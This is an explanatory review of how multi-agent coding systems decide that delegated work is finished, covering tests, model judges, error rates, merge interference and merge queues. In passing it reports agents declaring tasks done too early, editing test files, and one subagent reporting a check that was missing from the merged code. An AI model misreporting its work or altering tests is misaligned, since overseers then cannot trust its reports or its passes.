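# Executable acceptance checks and model judgment for confirming that an agent's task is complete

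## How an agent system decides that delegated work is finished

An agent system is software in which language models carry out tasks by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. When a task is large, the system may split it, give the parts to separate agents and merge what they produce. It must then decide whether the merged result meets the original goal, either by running the result or by having a model judge it. Most of what researchers know about this decision comes from coding agents, because in coding researchers can compare the decision with the results of tests hidden from the agent.

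In the simplest design, the agent that did the work also decides whether it is finished. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows this with Ark, a small teaching agent whose main loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the loop prompts the model for its next action. If the action is a tool call, such as reading a file or running the tests, Ark executes it and adds the output to its memory. If the action is "finish", the loop returns the result and ends.

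Delegation makes it harder to decide whether a task is finished, because the agent making the decision did not do all the work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how delegation works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A main agent starts each subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back at the end. In the paper's experiments, the sentence allowing delegation left the main agent to decide "how to integrate and verify" the subagents' contributions.

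### One task, from goal to decision

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes: "Product pages are slow because every view looks up the price in the database. Cache the prices. Also let staff change hundreds of prices at once by uploading a spreadsheet."

The main agent splits this into two subtasks. One subagent writes the price cache, which keeps each price in memory after the first lookup so that later page views can skip the database. The other writes the bulk update, which reads the spreadsheet and puts the new prices into the database. Each subagent tests its own part, finds that it works and reports success. The main agent then merges both sets of changes into one program.

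Both reports can be true while the shop is broken. If nothing clears the cache after a bulk update, customers keep seeing old prices. This kind of failure, which appears only when changes that work separately are combined, is called interference. To find out whether the goal is met, the main agent can use an executable check, which runs the merged shop and decides from what happens, or model judgment, which is a language model's verdict.

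Working systems often use several checks of both kinds. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) describe their own system, NS2. One agent splits a feature request into smaller ones, and other agents implement these in isolated sessions. Further agents then review the code, judge the quality of the tests and try the program out, and the work moves forward or goes back depending on what they find. A completion gate is a step that keeps an agent from finishing until some check has taken place. Even Ark allows for one. Its "finish" action first goes to a routine that checks the proposed changes, and if that routine returns nothing, the loop continues.

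### Executable checks, from the narrowest to the widest

A build turns source code into a program that can start. In the shop, the build would fail if the bulk update called a function that whoever wrote the cache had renamed. A successful build shows that the pieces fit together as code, but it shows very little about what they do.

Google's *Testing for Reliability* defines a unit test as one that exercises a separable piece of code, such as a function or a class, independently of the larger program. A unit test for the cache might store a price of 10 and check that reading it returns 10. An integration test covers several pieces together. It could run the bulk update against a real database and read the prices back. Narrow tests often replace the database or the payment service with a stand-in. Google's *Larger Testing* notes that the widest tests typically use more of the real components.

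A regression suite is a collection of tests, often of all these sizes, for behavior the program already had. Developers run it after a change to see whether something broke. The shop's suite would cover the checkout, discounts and tax, but not bulk updates, since nobody had written tests for a feature that did not exist.

The widest check is the end-to-end run, which uses the finished program through its user's interface, from input to final effect. For the shop, that means starting the server, opening a product page, uploading a spreadsheet as a member of staff, reloading the page and buying the product at the new price. In *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?*, Bender (2016) describes such a test as treating everything between the two ends as a black box. He warns that these tests are slower and harder to maintain than small ones, and flakier, meaning that they more often pass on one run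 and fail on the next with no change to the code. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add that an end-to-end test of an agent needs an environment close to the real one and has to check side effects such as files written and database entries changed. The shop's test needs a realistic environment too, so somebody must supply a database, a staff account and a way to pay without spending money.

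### What tells a test the right answer

Running a program only produces behavior, so a test also needs a way to determine the right outcome, which is called a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no verdict on some behavior. An oracle can be an assertion in the test ("the page shows 12"), a reference program whose output the new program should match, or the rule that the program must not crash.

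A test that checks whether a function recognizes 1900 as a leap year is useful only if the test's author knows that it wasn't one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses this example and sorts oracles, the means of deciding whether a test passes, by what justifies their verdicts. It lists seven sources: a specification, the current code and its tests, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, criteria supplied by a person, obvious signs of trouble such as a crash, and the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the 83 studies it reviews reach their verdicts without a specification. Identical assertions can have different sources. "A cached price expires after an hour" might come from the shop owner, or a model might have guessed it while writing the test. In the second case, the check is executable but still depends on a model's judgment, so the two categories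 overlap.

Most grading of changes to existing software uses two kinds of test, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and should pass after it, such as a test that uploads a spreadsheet to the shop and expects the new price. A pass-to-pass test covers existing behavior, such as the checkout, and should pass both before and after. The fail-to-pass test's initial failure matters as much as its later pass, because a test that already passed on the old shop could not have been testing the bulk update.

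Who can see the tests also matters. Hidden tests are tests the agent never sees, which someone else uses to grade its work. Self-tests are tests the agent writes or chooses for checking its own work.

### Model judgment: who judges, and what the judge sees

The judge may be the working agent itself, as in Ark, but this has sometimes worked badly. *NL2Repo-Bench* (late 2025) had agents build whole software libraries and counted how often they declared the job finished within 100 turns, which it treated as a sign of overconfidence. Qwen3-Thinking did so on 49% of the tasks, though newer models work longer before they stop. The alternative is a reviewer model, a separate model whose only task is to judge the work.

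The evidence available to the judge matters at least as much. Given only the final message ("cache and bulk update done, all tests pass"), the judge can assess little beyond whether the claim sounds complete. The transcript, which Huo and colleagues call the trajectory, records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, so the judge can see whether the tests ran. A careful judge that sees the code changes might notice that the bulk update never touches the cache, but it has to infer the program's behavior from the text. A judge with access to the running program can upload a spreadsheet and observe the result.

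*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) contains instructions for a reviewer with this last kind of access. The reviewer must list every requirement, rerun the relevant tests in full, reproduce the original bug and probe the live program. It must also treat a statement such as "8 tests passing" as unverified until it has checked. This is still model judgment because a model gives the verdict, but the model has better evidence to judge from.

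*OpenComputer* (2026) gives some idea of how much poor evidence affects judgments of whether a task is complete. On 120 tasks in which agents operated ordinary computer applications, a model working from the record of the agent's actions agreed with human graders on 95, while a programmed check that read the application's state directly agreed on 113. The model did worst where agents used the terminal heavily, because it saw only a small part of the terminal. The two methods differed in both the evidence they used and how they judged it, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same model would have done if it had seen the application's state.

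### The two error rates

A check can accept work that does not meet the goal (a false acceptance) or reject work that does (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues formally define a property that rules out each error, using a ground truth *G* that always gives the right answer. An oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D* implies *G*), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G* implies *D*). They note that, in general, no oracle can be both.

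Their definitions concern single observed behaviors, but a completion check has to assess a whole program. A test suite can therefore accept a broken online shop because an oracle is wrong, or because no test loads a product page after a bulk update, even if every oracle is right.

False rejection is easier to overlook. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report said the library ignored a certain setting. The hidden test required the fix to raise a warning with exact wording that the developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not see, so a good fix would almost certainly have failed.

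How far to trust a pass depends on both rates and on how much of the incoming work is correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 merged results, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. A test gate accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The gate accepts 69 results, and 57 of them are correct, or 83%. In general, if *c* is the share of incoming work that is correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of accepted work that is correct is

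$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)a}$$

A pass from the same gate is less reliable when fewer of the incoming results are correct. If only 20 of the 100 are correct, the gate accepts 19 correct and 24 wrong ones, so most of the results it accepts are wrong. False acceptance affects the share of accepted results that are correct more than false rejection does. In the original example, halving the false acceptance rate to 15% raises that share from 83% to 90%, while eliminating false rejection barely changes it. This is one reason to add a second check that catches different mistakes.

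False rejections send finished work back to the agent, which costs money and can damage the work. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tracked the edits coding agents made to their changes after the agents' own tests had passed. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these edits broke more than they repaired.

Measuring the two rates requires work whose correctness is already known. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures them for agent-written checks by running each finished check on a hidden set of candidate solutions, labeled valid or invalid, and comparing the verdicts with the labels. The operator of a live system has no such labels. In the example above, the operator would see only the table's totals of 69 acceptances and 31 rejections.

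### Why grading a benchmark is a different job

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on completion checks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real bug reports and requests in Python projects, screened by human developers and graded with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a command line; its version 2.0 has 89, each with an instruction, an isolated environment, a test suite and a model solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
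- NL2Repo-Bench, or NL2Repo for short, asks for 104 Python libraries, each from a single requirements document, and grades them with the original project's tests.
- ProgramBench, from Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asks agents to rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a copy that they can run but not read, and grades with hidden end-to-end tests.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are close to solved. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on the first and 89.1% on the second, compared with 75.3% on NL2Repo. SWE-bench Verified has also lost some credibility as a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and Gorinova and colleagues report that OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

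The meaning of a score depends on how much of the program each test runs, especially when work is delegated. Lyu and colleagues scored programs every five minutes while GPT-5.6 Sol was building them. NL2Repo's tests check modules separately, and after five minutes the version with subagents already passed 47% of the tests, against 17% for a single agent. On ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program, both scored zero. No ProgramBench test can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules, and the main agent with subagents got to that file later than the single agent did.

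A benchmark grader uses tests derived from an existing solution to the task. It runs them after the agent has stopped, and a few wrong verdicts among hundreds of tasks may still leave a usable ranking of models. In the shop, nobody has a finished version with a working cache and bulk update. The main agent has the owner's request, the old regression suite, any self-tests the subagents wrote, and a model's opinion. It must judge this one program, and its decision determines whether work continues. Some live tasks do have a reference to test against. For example, a team moving a program from one language to another can run the old version for comparison, much as agents do on ProgramBench.

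Agents on these benchmarks must decide when to stop without seeing the hidden tests, and some have decided poorly. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard ProgramBench tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On another hard task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. The later GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% on the same task.

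In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and scored the code after each command. They calculated that a rule with access to the hidden tests during a run could cut costs by 73 to 90%. About half of the saving would come from stopping as soon as the code was correct, and the rest from abandoning runs that would never succeed.

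## Parts that pass alone and fail when merged

Interference failures happen because each subagent writes and tests its change against the program as it was when work began, while another subagent may be altering something the change relies on.

### A stale price, line by line

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, study such failures with a benchmark named STALE. Their opening example is a small version of the online shop's problem, with two workers who cannot see each other's code. With some names altered, the two changes look like this:

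```python
# First change: the cache
cached = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cached:
        cached[item] = db[item]
    return cached[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cached.pop(item, None)

# Second change: the bulk update
def bulk_update(new_prices):
    db.update(new_prices)
```

`get_price` caches prices. `update_price` writes the new price to the database and then deletes the cached copy, so the next read fetches the new price. In the program the first worker saw, prices changed only through `update_price`, so the cache could not go out of date. The second worker's `bulk_update` writes directly to the database, which was correct in a program without a cache.

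Suppose the merged program starts with item x at 100 in the database and an empty cache:

| Call | Database afterwards | Cache afterwards | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_price("x")` | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| `bulk_update({"x": 80})` | 80 | 100 | nothing |
| `get_price("x")` | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last call should return 80. The cache works only if every write to a price also clears the cached copy. This rule, called an invariant, did not exist yet when the second worker started.

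Other failures of this kind are simpler. One change may rename a function or add a required argument while the other still calls the old version. One part may return a list where the other expects a dictionary. Two subagents may write slightly different versions of the same helper function, or one may overwrite the other's version of a file. The stale price is harder to notice than a call to a missing function because the program keeps running and shows a plausible number.

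### Conflicts that version control reports, and those it misses

Git, the usual version control system for code, merges two changes by comparing both with the latest version they have in common. If the changes touch different lines, Git keeps both. If they overlap, or if one deletes a file that the other edits, Git stops and reports a textual conflict that a person or an agent must resolve. The cache and the bulk update merge without a textual conflict.

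*MergirafSemi* (2026) illustrates how comparing lines can report a conflict between two compatible edits, or combine two clashing edits because they are on different lines. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, use "semantic conflict" for changes that unintentionally affect the behavior of other changes integrated in parallel. They write that the merge tools developers use in practice cannot detect these conflicts. SMAT, a research tool that looks for them by generating and running unit tests, also misses many.

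*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) places a third kind of conflict, the build conflict, between textual and semantic conflicts. For example, one change adds a required argument to a function, and another adds a call without it. If the language's compiler checks such calls, the merged code doesn't compile, so the conflict shows up before the program runs. In Python, the error usually appears only when the program reaches the faulty call.

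Textual conflicts are the easiest to count, because anyone with the project's history can replay a merge. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, replayed 107,026 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with their target branch. The rate was about 10% for requests that changed around two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. The sample excludes all merged requests, so these rates can't be applied to agents' work in general.

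A system that delegates has to merge agents' changes with each other, and Xu and colleagues measured something closer to that. They took pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time, one pair per project, and could replay 716 of them. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs written by two different products. The same researchers' follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), gives weaker support for the idea that mixing products is risky. It compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and found 17 conflicts in same-product pairs and 26 in mixed pairs, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.078).

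The follow-up also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%) arose between pull requests that had edited no file in common. The two requests had often started from different versions of the project, so merging them also combined changes that other people had made between those versions. The researchers could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs on a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Giving subagents separate files is therefore a safer way to avoid textual conflicts if they all start from the same version. Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only which files each request had edited, flagged 2 of the 79 conflicts, so a model with only that information can't replace the merge. A trial merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend running one on every pair. They add that a clean merge is no evidence that the code compiles or behaves correctly.

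### Measuring interference

Behavioral conflicts are harder to count, because a test that fails on the merged code may also have failed before the merge. STALE therefore runs tests on each change alone and on the combination. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the tests that fail with each change alone, and $F_{\text{merged}}$ the tests that fail on the merged code. The interference count is the number of tests in the last set that are in neither of the others:

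$$\Delta = |F_{\text{merged}} \setminus (F_1 \cup F_2)|$$

If the merged code fails tests 3, 7 and 8, but the first change alone already fails test 7, the count is 2. One defect can make several tests fail, so Xia and colleagues also record whether the count is above zero. They merge exactly the code they tested separately, so a difference between two runs of the same agent cannot be mistaken for interference.

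The same tests have to run on each change alone and on the merged code. At first, the researchers ran each change against only its own task's tests, but ran the merged code against the tests of both tasks. If the second change alone broke one of the first task's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited test files, which could keep the intended tests from applying consistently. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the combined suite in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

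The subtraction can miss merge failures when the changes add new features. A test of the bulk update must fail on the version with only the cache, because that version has no bulk update. Taken literally, the formula then excludes the test from the count, even if it is the one that would catch the stale price. For a new feature, it is fairer to compare the merged code with the change that supplies the feature. Xia and colleagues describe their count on the constructed tasks below in roughly those terms.

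The first results come from Django, a Python web framework. Xia and colleagues paired accepted pull requests that had edited a common file, and kept 417 pairs whose original versions merged cleanly and whose tests were valid from a shared starting point. Agents then solved the two tasks in each pair separately. One of the 834 runs showed interference, in a single test. A low number is unsurprising because the developers and reviewers of those pull requests may already have made them compatible, and the selection removed pairs with textual conflicts, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The grading program also left out the tests of new features if it applied the formula literally.

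On another set of tasks, the researchers made interference almost unavoidable. They took 12 real Django helper functions and scripted three breaking changes to each: a new name, an extra required argument, or a result wrapped in an object. In each run, GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that had to use one of the helpers, without seeing the change to it. In one task, the script renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent wrote a function that strips spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`. This function passed alone and merged cleanly, but the merged program crashed because the name `phone2numeric` no longer existed. Interference occurred in 105 of the 108 runs (97%).

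When the agent instead received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the remaining failures were easier to see because they caused a textual conflict. This sometimes happened when the agent was told about a new required argument and edited the helper itself. The messages were better than a working system could usually provide, since each described a finished change completely and accurately.

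The 1 in 834 rate comes from work whose originals had been through review, and the 97% rate comes from changes designed to break a function that the agent had to call, so neither is an estimate of how common interference is in practice. Xia and colleagues write that estimating the real rate would require records of parallel agent work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

### What the parts have to agree on

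In the Django tasks, one side changed something that already existed. Subagents can also produce code that doesn't match when both build something new and the instructions leave a shared choice open. Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this in *The Specification Gap* with 51 tasks, each to write a Python class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it. Two agents each wrote half of the functions. One had instructions to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, and neither saw the code that sets up the shared data. A program then joined the halves without repairing anything.

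With full documentation, which named the data structures and gave examples, the joined classes passed 58% of their tests on average. With only the functions' names and arguments, they passed 25%. A single agent that wrote the whole class scored 89% with full documentation and 56% with only the names and arguments. Part of the gap between one agent and two came from the hidden setup code. Two agents that could see it and had full documentation reached 71%, still well below the single agent's 89%.

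In a second experiment, on 53 tasks, two agents again worked from names and arguments alone, and a third agent merged their halves. Chacón Sartori varied what the merging agent received. One input was a conflict report from a program that compared the structure of the two halves and listed mismatches, such as where one used a list and the other a dictionary.

| Merging agent's specification | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
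|---|---|---|
| Names and arguments only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full documentation | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The full specification raised the share of passing tests by 36 points. The conflict reports did not improve the result, and combining them with the full specification gave a somewhat worse result than the specification alone. A report might show that one half of the class uses lists and the other uses dictionaries, but only the specification shows which one the class should use.

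An agent with the full specification could have written the class itself instead of merging the two halves, and its score of 88.9% is nearly the same as a single agent's 88.3%. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the halves was worth keeping. The opposing preferences were also planted, and the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025. The result is still a reason for the main agent in the shop to merge with the owner's original request at hand, along with any decisions it made while splitting the work.

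Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, used newer models and larger programs. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests. In 85 "contradictory" pairs, both requests need the same code to change in ways that clash, although a solution satisfying both exists. In 70 "complementary" pairs, the two parts must agree on an interface, for instance on whether a lookup returns a list or a dictionary. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, with these success rates:

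| Who does the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent with both requests, delegating each to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents in parallel, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

The large drops, from 62% to 16% and from 86% to 57%, occur when each agent knows only its own request, as in a company where different people give agents separate orders. The delegating agent in the second row is closer to the systems described here, and it lost much less. But six other combinations of model and agent software lost more from delegating, averaging 60% and 72% with one agent, and 46% and 59% when that agent delegated. Mediratta and colleagues selected every pair because it requires coordination, and warn that their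 rates do not predict how often such clashes arise.

Contradictory and complementary requests also fail in different ways. In 58% of parallel agents' failures on contradictory requests, each half passed its own tests but no way of merging the halves passed both sets. Nearly all of those cases (98%) produced a textual conflict, so the merge would at least have exposed the problem. In 53% of the failures on complementary requests, the halves merged cleanly and then failed because they differed on a name, a function's arguments or the shape of the data. A completion check is more useful in those cases because the merge doesn't expose the problem.

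Messaging seems to help agents avoid overlapping edits more than it helps them make their parts fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks, with each agent building one feature. The two features could coexist but touched related code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. Allowing messages significantly reduced textual conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what parameter values their code should use. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

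These early-2026 results come from models that are no longer current, and agents now seem to discuss more useful things. In 74% of ParallACT's conversations on complementary tasks, the agents reached a concrete agreement on names, arguments or who would edit what. Timing was a bigger problem. About a third of messages went unread, and only 21–23% reached the other agent before its first edit.

CooperBench also shows why a subagent's report is weak evidence about the merged result. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. The other agent was working on a separate copy and could not verify the report.

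### Subagents that share files

Subagents often work on the same files at once, so one can damage another's work before any merge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. Annotators read all 1,062 runs in which the agents were allowed to delegate and compared each with the matching run without subagents. They labeled 804 coordination problems in 650 of the runs.

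Problems with shared files and merging were the largest group, at 33.2% of the total. Most of these were uncoordinated writes to the same or related files. Annotators labeled 120 cases as overwritten deliverables. In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program when a subagent replaced two of its files with a different layout, and the main agent had to reconcile the two. The program still passed its official test, so these percentages describe problems that occurred during runs and are not failure rates. On LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks in the study, all three products passed more tests with subagents than without.

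Agents also overwrite each other when they take turns. In ParallACT's contradictory tasks, the second agent substantially overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. The first agent's request then passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% without overwriting. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting across all tasks, from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own request and took them for mistaken attempts at it.

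Some of the problems matter for a completion check even though they are rarer. Li and colleagues found 16 cases in which no agent was responsible for a necessary piece of work. Kimi Code, rebuilding a library named verifiers, gave five subagents the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client. No agent was assigned the core module, and the result passed no official tests. In another run, Kimi Code divided the 22 commands of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, among 20 subagents, but time ran out before it could combine and test their work. The program built successfully, but some commands were missing, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

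In five cases, related parts had no agreed interface. For example, Kimi Code had one subagent write file-permission functions and another write tests for them. The functions returned an integer, but the tests expected text such as "755". The first test run on the combined code had nine failures, and the main agent fixed the mismatches. In seven more cases, someone changed the program after the final check, so that check did not cover the delivered version.

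### What separate tests and a reader of the code can catch

When a subtask's tests run on a copy containing only one of two changes, they cannot detect a failure that occurs only when both are present. Better tests do not remove this limit. When Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent debug against the benchmark's own tests for its request, joint success on contradictory tasks reached only 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent that had the tests for both requests.

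Rerunning those tests on the merged code catches some of these failures. The test for the phone-number function fails once it runs with the renamed helper. The stale price may still go undetected. A natural test of the cache changes a price through `update_price`, and a natural test of the bulk update starts with an empty cache, so both pass on the merged code. To expose the bug, a test has to read a price, run a bulk update and read the price again, and neither subagent had a reason to write one. Tests that use a stand-in for the other part can also miss failures. If the cache's author assumes that a lookup returns a dictionary and builds the stand-in that way, the test keeps passing when the real lookup returns a list.

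Work that nobody owned, such as the core module of verifiers, probably has no subtask tests, so only a check of the whole request is less likely to overlook it. After an overwrite, a subagent's earlier test pass may apply to code that no longer exists. Rerunning the tests helps only if the overwrite left them in place.

A reader comparing both changes could in principle see many of these problems without running anything. The text contains the renamed helper and the call to its old name, the list and the dictionary, the integer and the "755", and both copies of the duplicated function. Comparing the merged files with the original request would reveal a missing module. The stale price is harder to spot because the only sign that every write must clear the cache is one line in `update_price`, which someone reading only the bulk update would not see.

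Chacón Sartori's conflict reports came from a program that compares code without running it, and its results give a rough idea of what this method can find. Across all levels of documentation, the program flagged 63% of the merges that later passed fewer than half their tests. It missed cases such as two halves that both used dictionaries but stored values under different names. When the agents had full documentation, more than half of its warnings concerned merges that passed at least half their tests, because two parts can store data differently and still work together. A language model can follow the meaning of code in ways this program cannot, so these figures do not set a limit for model judgment.

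Some failures leave no trace in the code changes. In one Claude Code run, two subagents used the same temporary folder for their test data, and one unknowingly kept testing with the other's files. Another subagent replaced the Git program that the rest of the run relied on. Someone reading only the finished code could not tell that the earlier test results were unreliable.

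## Running the merged program: builds, regression suites and end-to-end runs

Each subagent's tests cover its own copy of the program, so the main agent has to run the merged program itself. An executable gate does this in stages and stops at the first failure. For the online shop, it could look like this:

```python
def gate(base, changes):
    shop = clean_checkout(base)
    for change in changes:
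        if not merge(shop, change):
            return "textual conflict"
    if not build(shop):
        return "does not build"
    if not run_tests(shop, "requested behavior"):
        return "request not met"
    if not run_tests(shop, "regression"):
        return "old behavior broken"
    running = start(shop, new_database())
    if not end_to_end(running):
        return "fails in use"
    if not stored_data_correct(running.database):
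        return "wrong data left behind"
    return "accept"
```

### What each step catches

The clean checkout is a fresh copy of the project with only the subagents' committed changes added. It exposes work that depends on something left in a subagent's folder, such as a file the subagent never committed or a package it installed by hand. A pass shows that the committed changes combine without a textual conflict. The copy can still differ from the shop's real server, which may run another version of the database.

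The build compiles or installs the merged program and catches basic integration mistakes, which agents do make. In one ProgramBench run by Lyu and colleagues, the program passed 747 hidden tests after 2.5 hours. The main agent then merged a subagent's commit, left Git's conflict markers in a 7,455-line source file, and finished with a program that did not build. In an NL2Repo run, a single agent left two copies of the same library in its workspace, so installation failed and the run scored zero. A program can still build when its behavior is wrong, as the shop with stale prices does.

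Tests of the requested behavior come from the owner's request. For the shop, one test should open a product page, upload a spreadsheet, and open the page again to catch the stale price. Passing shows that the tested cases work, but faults in untested parts of the request go undetected. A misreading of the request also goes undetected if whoever wrote the test misread it the same way as whoever wrote the code.

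The regression suite should come from the version before the work began, in case a subagent edited the tests. A pass shows that the old behavior still works wherever the suite covers it. A program without the bulk update can also pass, so this suite can't confirm that the feature was added.

For the end-to-end run, the gate starts the finished shop with a new database and uses it as a customer and a member of staff would. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades 56 programs this way. Its harness builds and starts each service, then tests it only through web requests. If a service needs an outside system, such as a payment provider, the harness supplies a stand-in with fixed behavior.

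Even when the whole program is run, the result depends on which tests are used. GPT-5.5's services passed every test on 55.4% of the tasks when the suite had 7,250 tests, but on 28.6% after the researchers added 640 more. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.9% to 17.9%. The added tests were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that exposed a defect in their own reference service and had support in the written specification. The models' failures mostly involved inconsistent stored data, one user's access to another's records, and multi-step workflows. Few came from missing pages or syntax errors.

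After the end-to-end run, the last step reads the database directly. Suppose one of the spreadsheet's 300 rows contains a negative price. The page may report success even though the database holds the negative price, or the upload has also changed products that were not in the spreadsheet. The check therefore needs a list of what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. The page still has to be checked as well, because in the stale-price bug the database holds the correct price of 80 while the customer sees 100. Neither check catches later effects, such as a nightly job that emails invoices, unless the gate triggers them.

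### Three of these gates on real requests

*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses three gates to grade agents that take over a project midway. The 37 requests come from seven projects, which include websites, circuit boards, Word templates and security reports. The Build gate checks that the code builds or the project files are valid, the Target gate tests the requested change, and the Regression gate tests earlier requirements that still apply. Before using a request, the researchers confirmed that the starting project passed Build and Regression and failed Target. They dropped three requests because the starting project already passed Target.

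Six combinations of model and agent software attempted every request. In one condition, they received the project's full message history and the new request. In another, they received a correct list of the requirements that should hold afterward. These are the average pass rates, with runs that submitted nothing counted as failures:

| Gate | With full history | With correct requirements |
|---|---|---|
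| Build | 58.6% | 96.4% |
| Target | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Regression | 51.4% | 91.0% |
| All three | 5.0% | 8.1% |

Agents given correct requirements submitted 219 projects. Of these, 184 passed Build and Regression but failed Target, and 18 passed all three. A gate with only a build and a regression suite would have passed an agent that changed nothing. It would have accepted 202 of the submitted projects, of which 9% did what the client had asked.

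Some of the 184 may be false rejections. The researchers' entry conditions don't rule out tests that are too strict, because a Target test that no solution could pass would also fail on the starting project. The numbers are better evidence that Build and Regression accept unfinished work than that current agents fail nine requests in ten.

### Testing the merge before it reaches the main branch

Suppose the cache and the bulk update each pass the gate when added separately to the current shop. If the system then adds both to the main branch, customers get a version that no test has run on. A merge queue prevents this. It takes changes in order, builds the exact version that would result from adding the next one, runs the gate on that version, and moves the main branch to it only if the gate passes.

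The queue would first test the shop with the cache and accept it. It would then add the bulk update, and a test for the stale price would fail. The bulk update would go back to its subagent, and the main branch would keep working. To save time, a queue can assume the cache will pass and test both versions at once. If the cache fails, the queue discards the second result and tests the bulk update on its own. The guarantee covers only the version that the gate ran on, so even a small later edit requires another run.

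Geng and Neubig (2026) built a related procedure for agents in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. A manager model gives tasks to several "engineers", each with its own copy of the project. An engineer runs the relevant tests before committing, and the manager then merges the commit. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer who made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict in its own copy and submits again.

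With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system scored 59.1% on building Python libraries when the engineers worked in separate copies, compared with 56.1% when they shared a folder and 53.1% for a single agent. On reproducing the code of research papers, the scores were 63.3%, 55.5% and 57.2%, so sharing a folder was worse there than using a single agent. However, the engineers run their tests before the merge, whereas a merge queue would repeat them on the combined version.

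When a merge of many changes fails, the system has to find the change responsible. If the failure is in a regression test that passed before the work began, the system can use binary search. It applies the first half of the changes, runs the test to determine which half introduced the failure, and repeats the process within that half. With 16 changes, this takes four runs. The search assumes that the failure persists once it appears and that the test always gives the same result on the same code.

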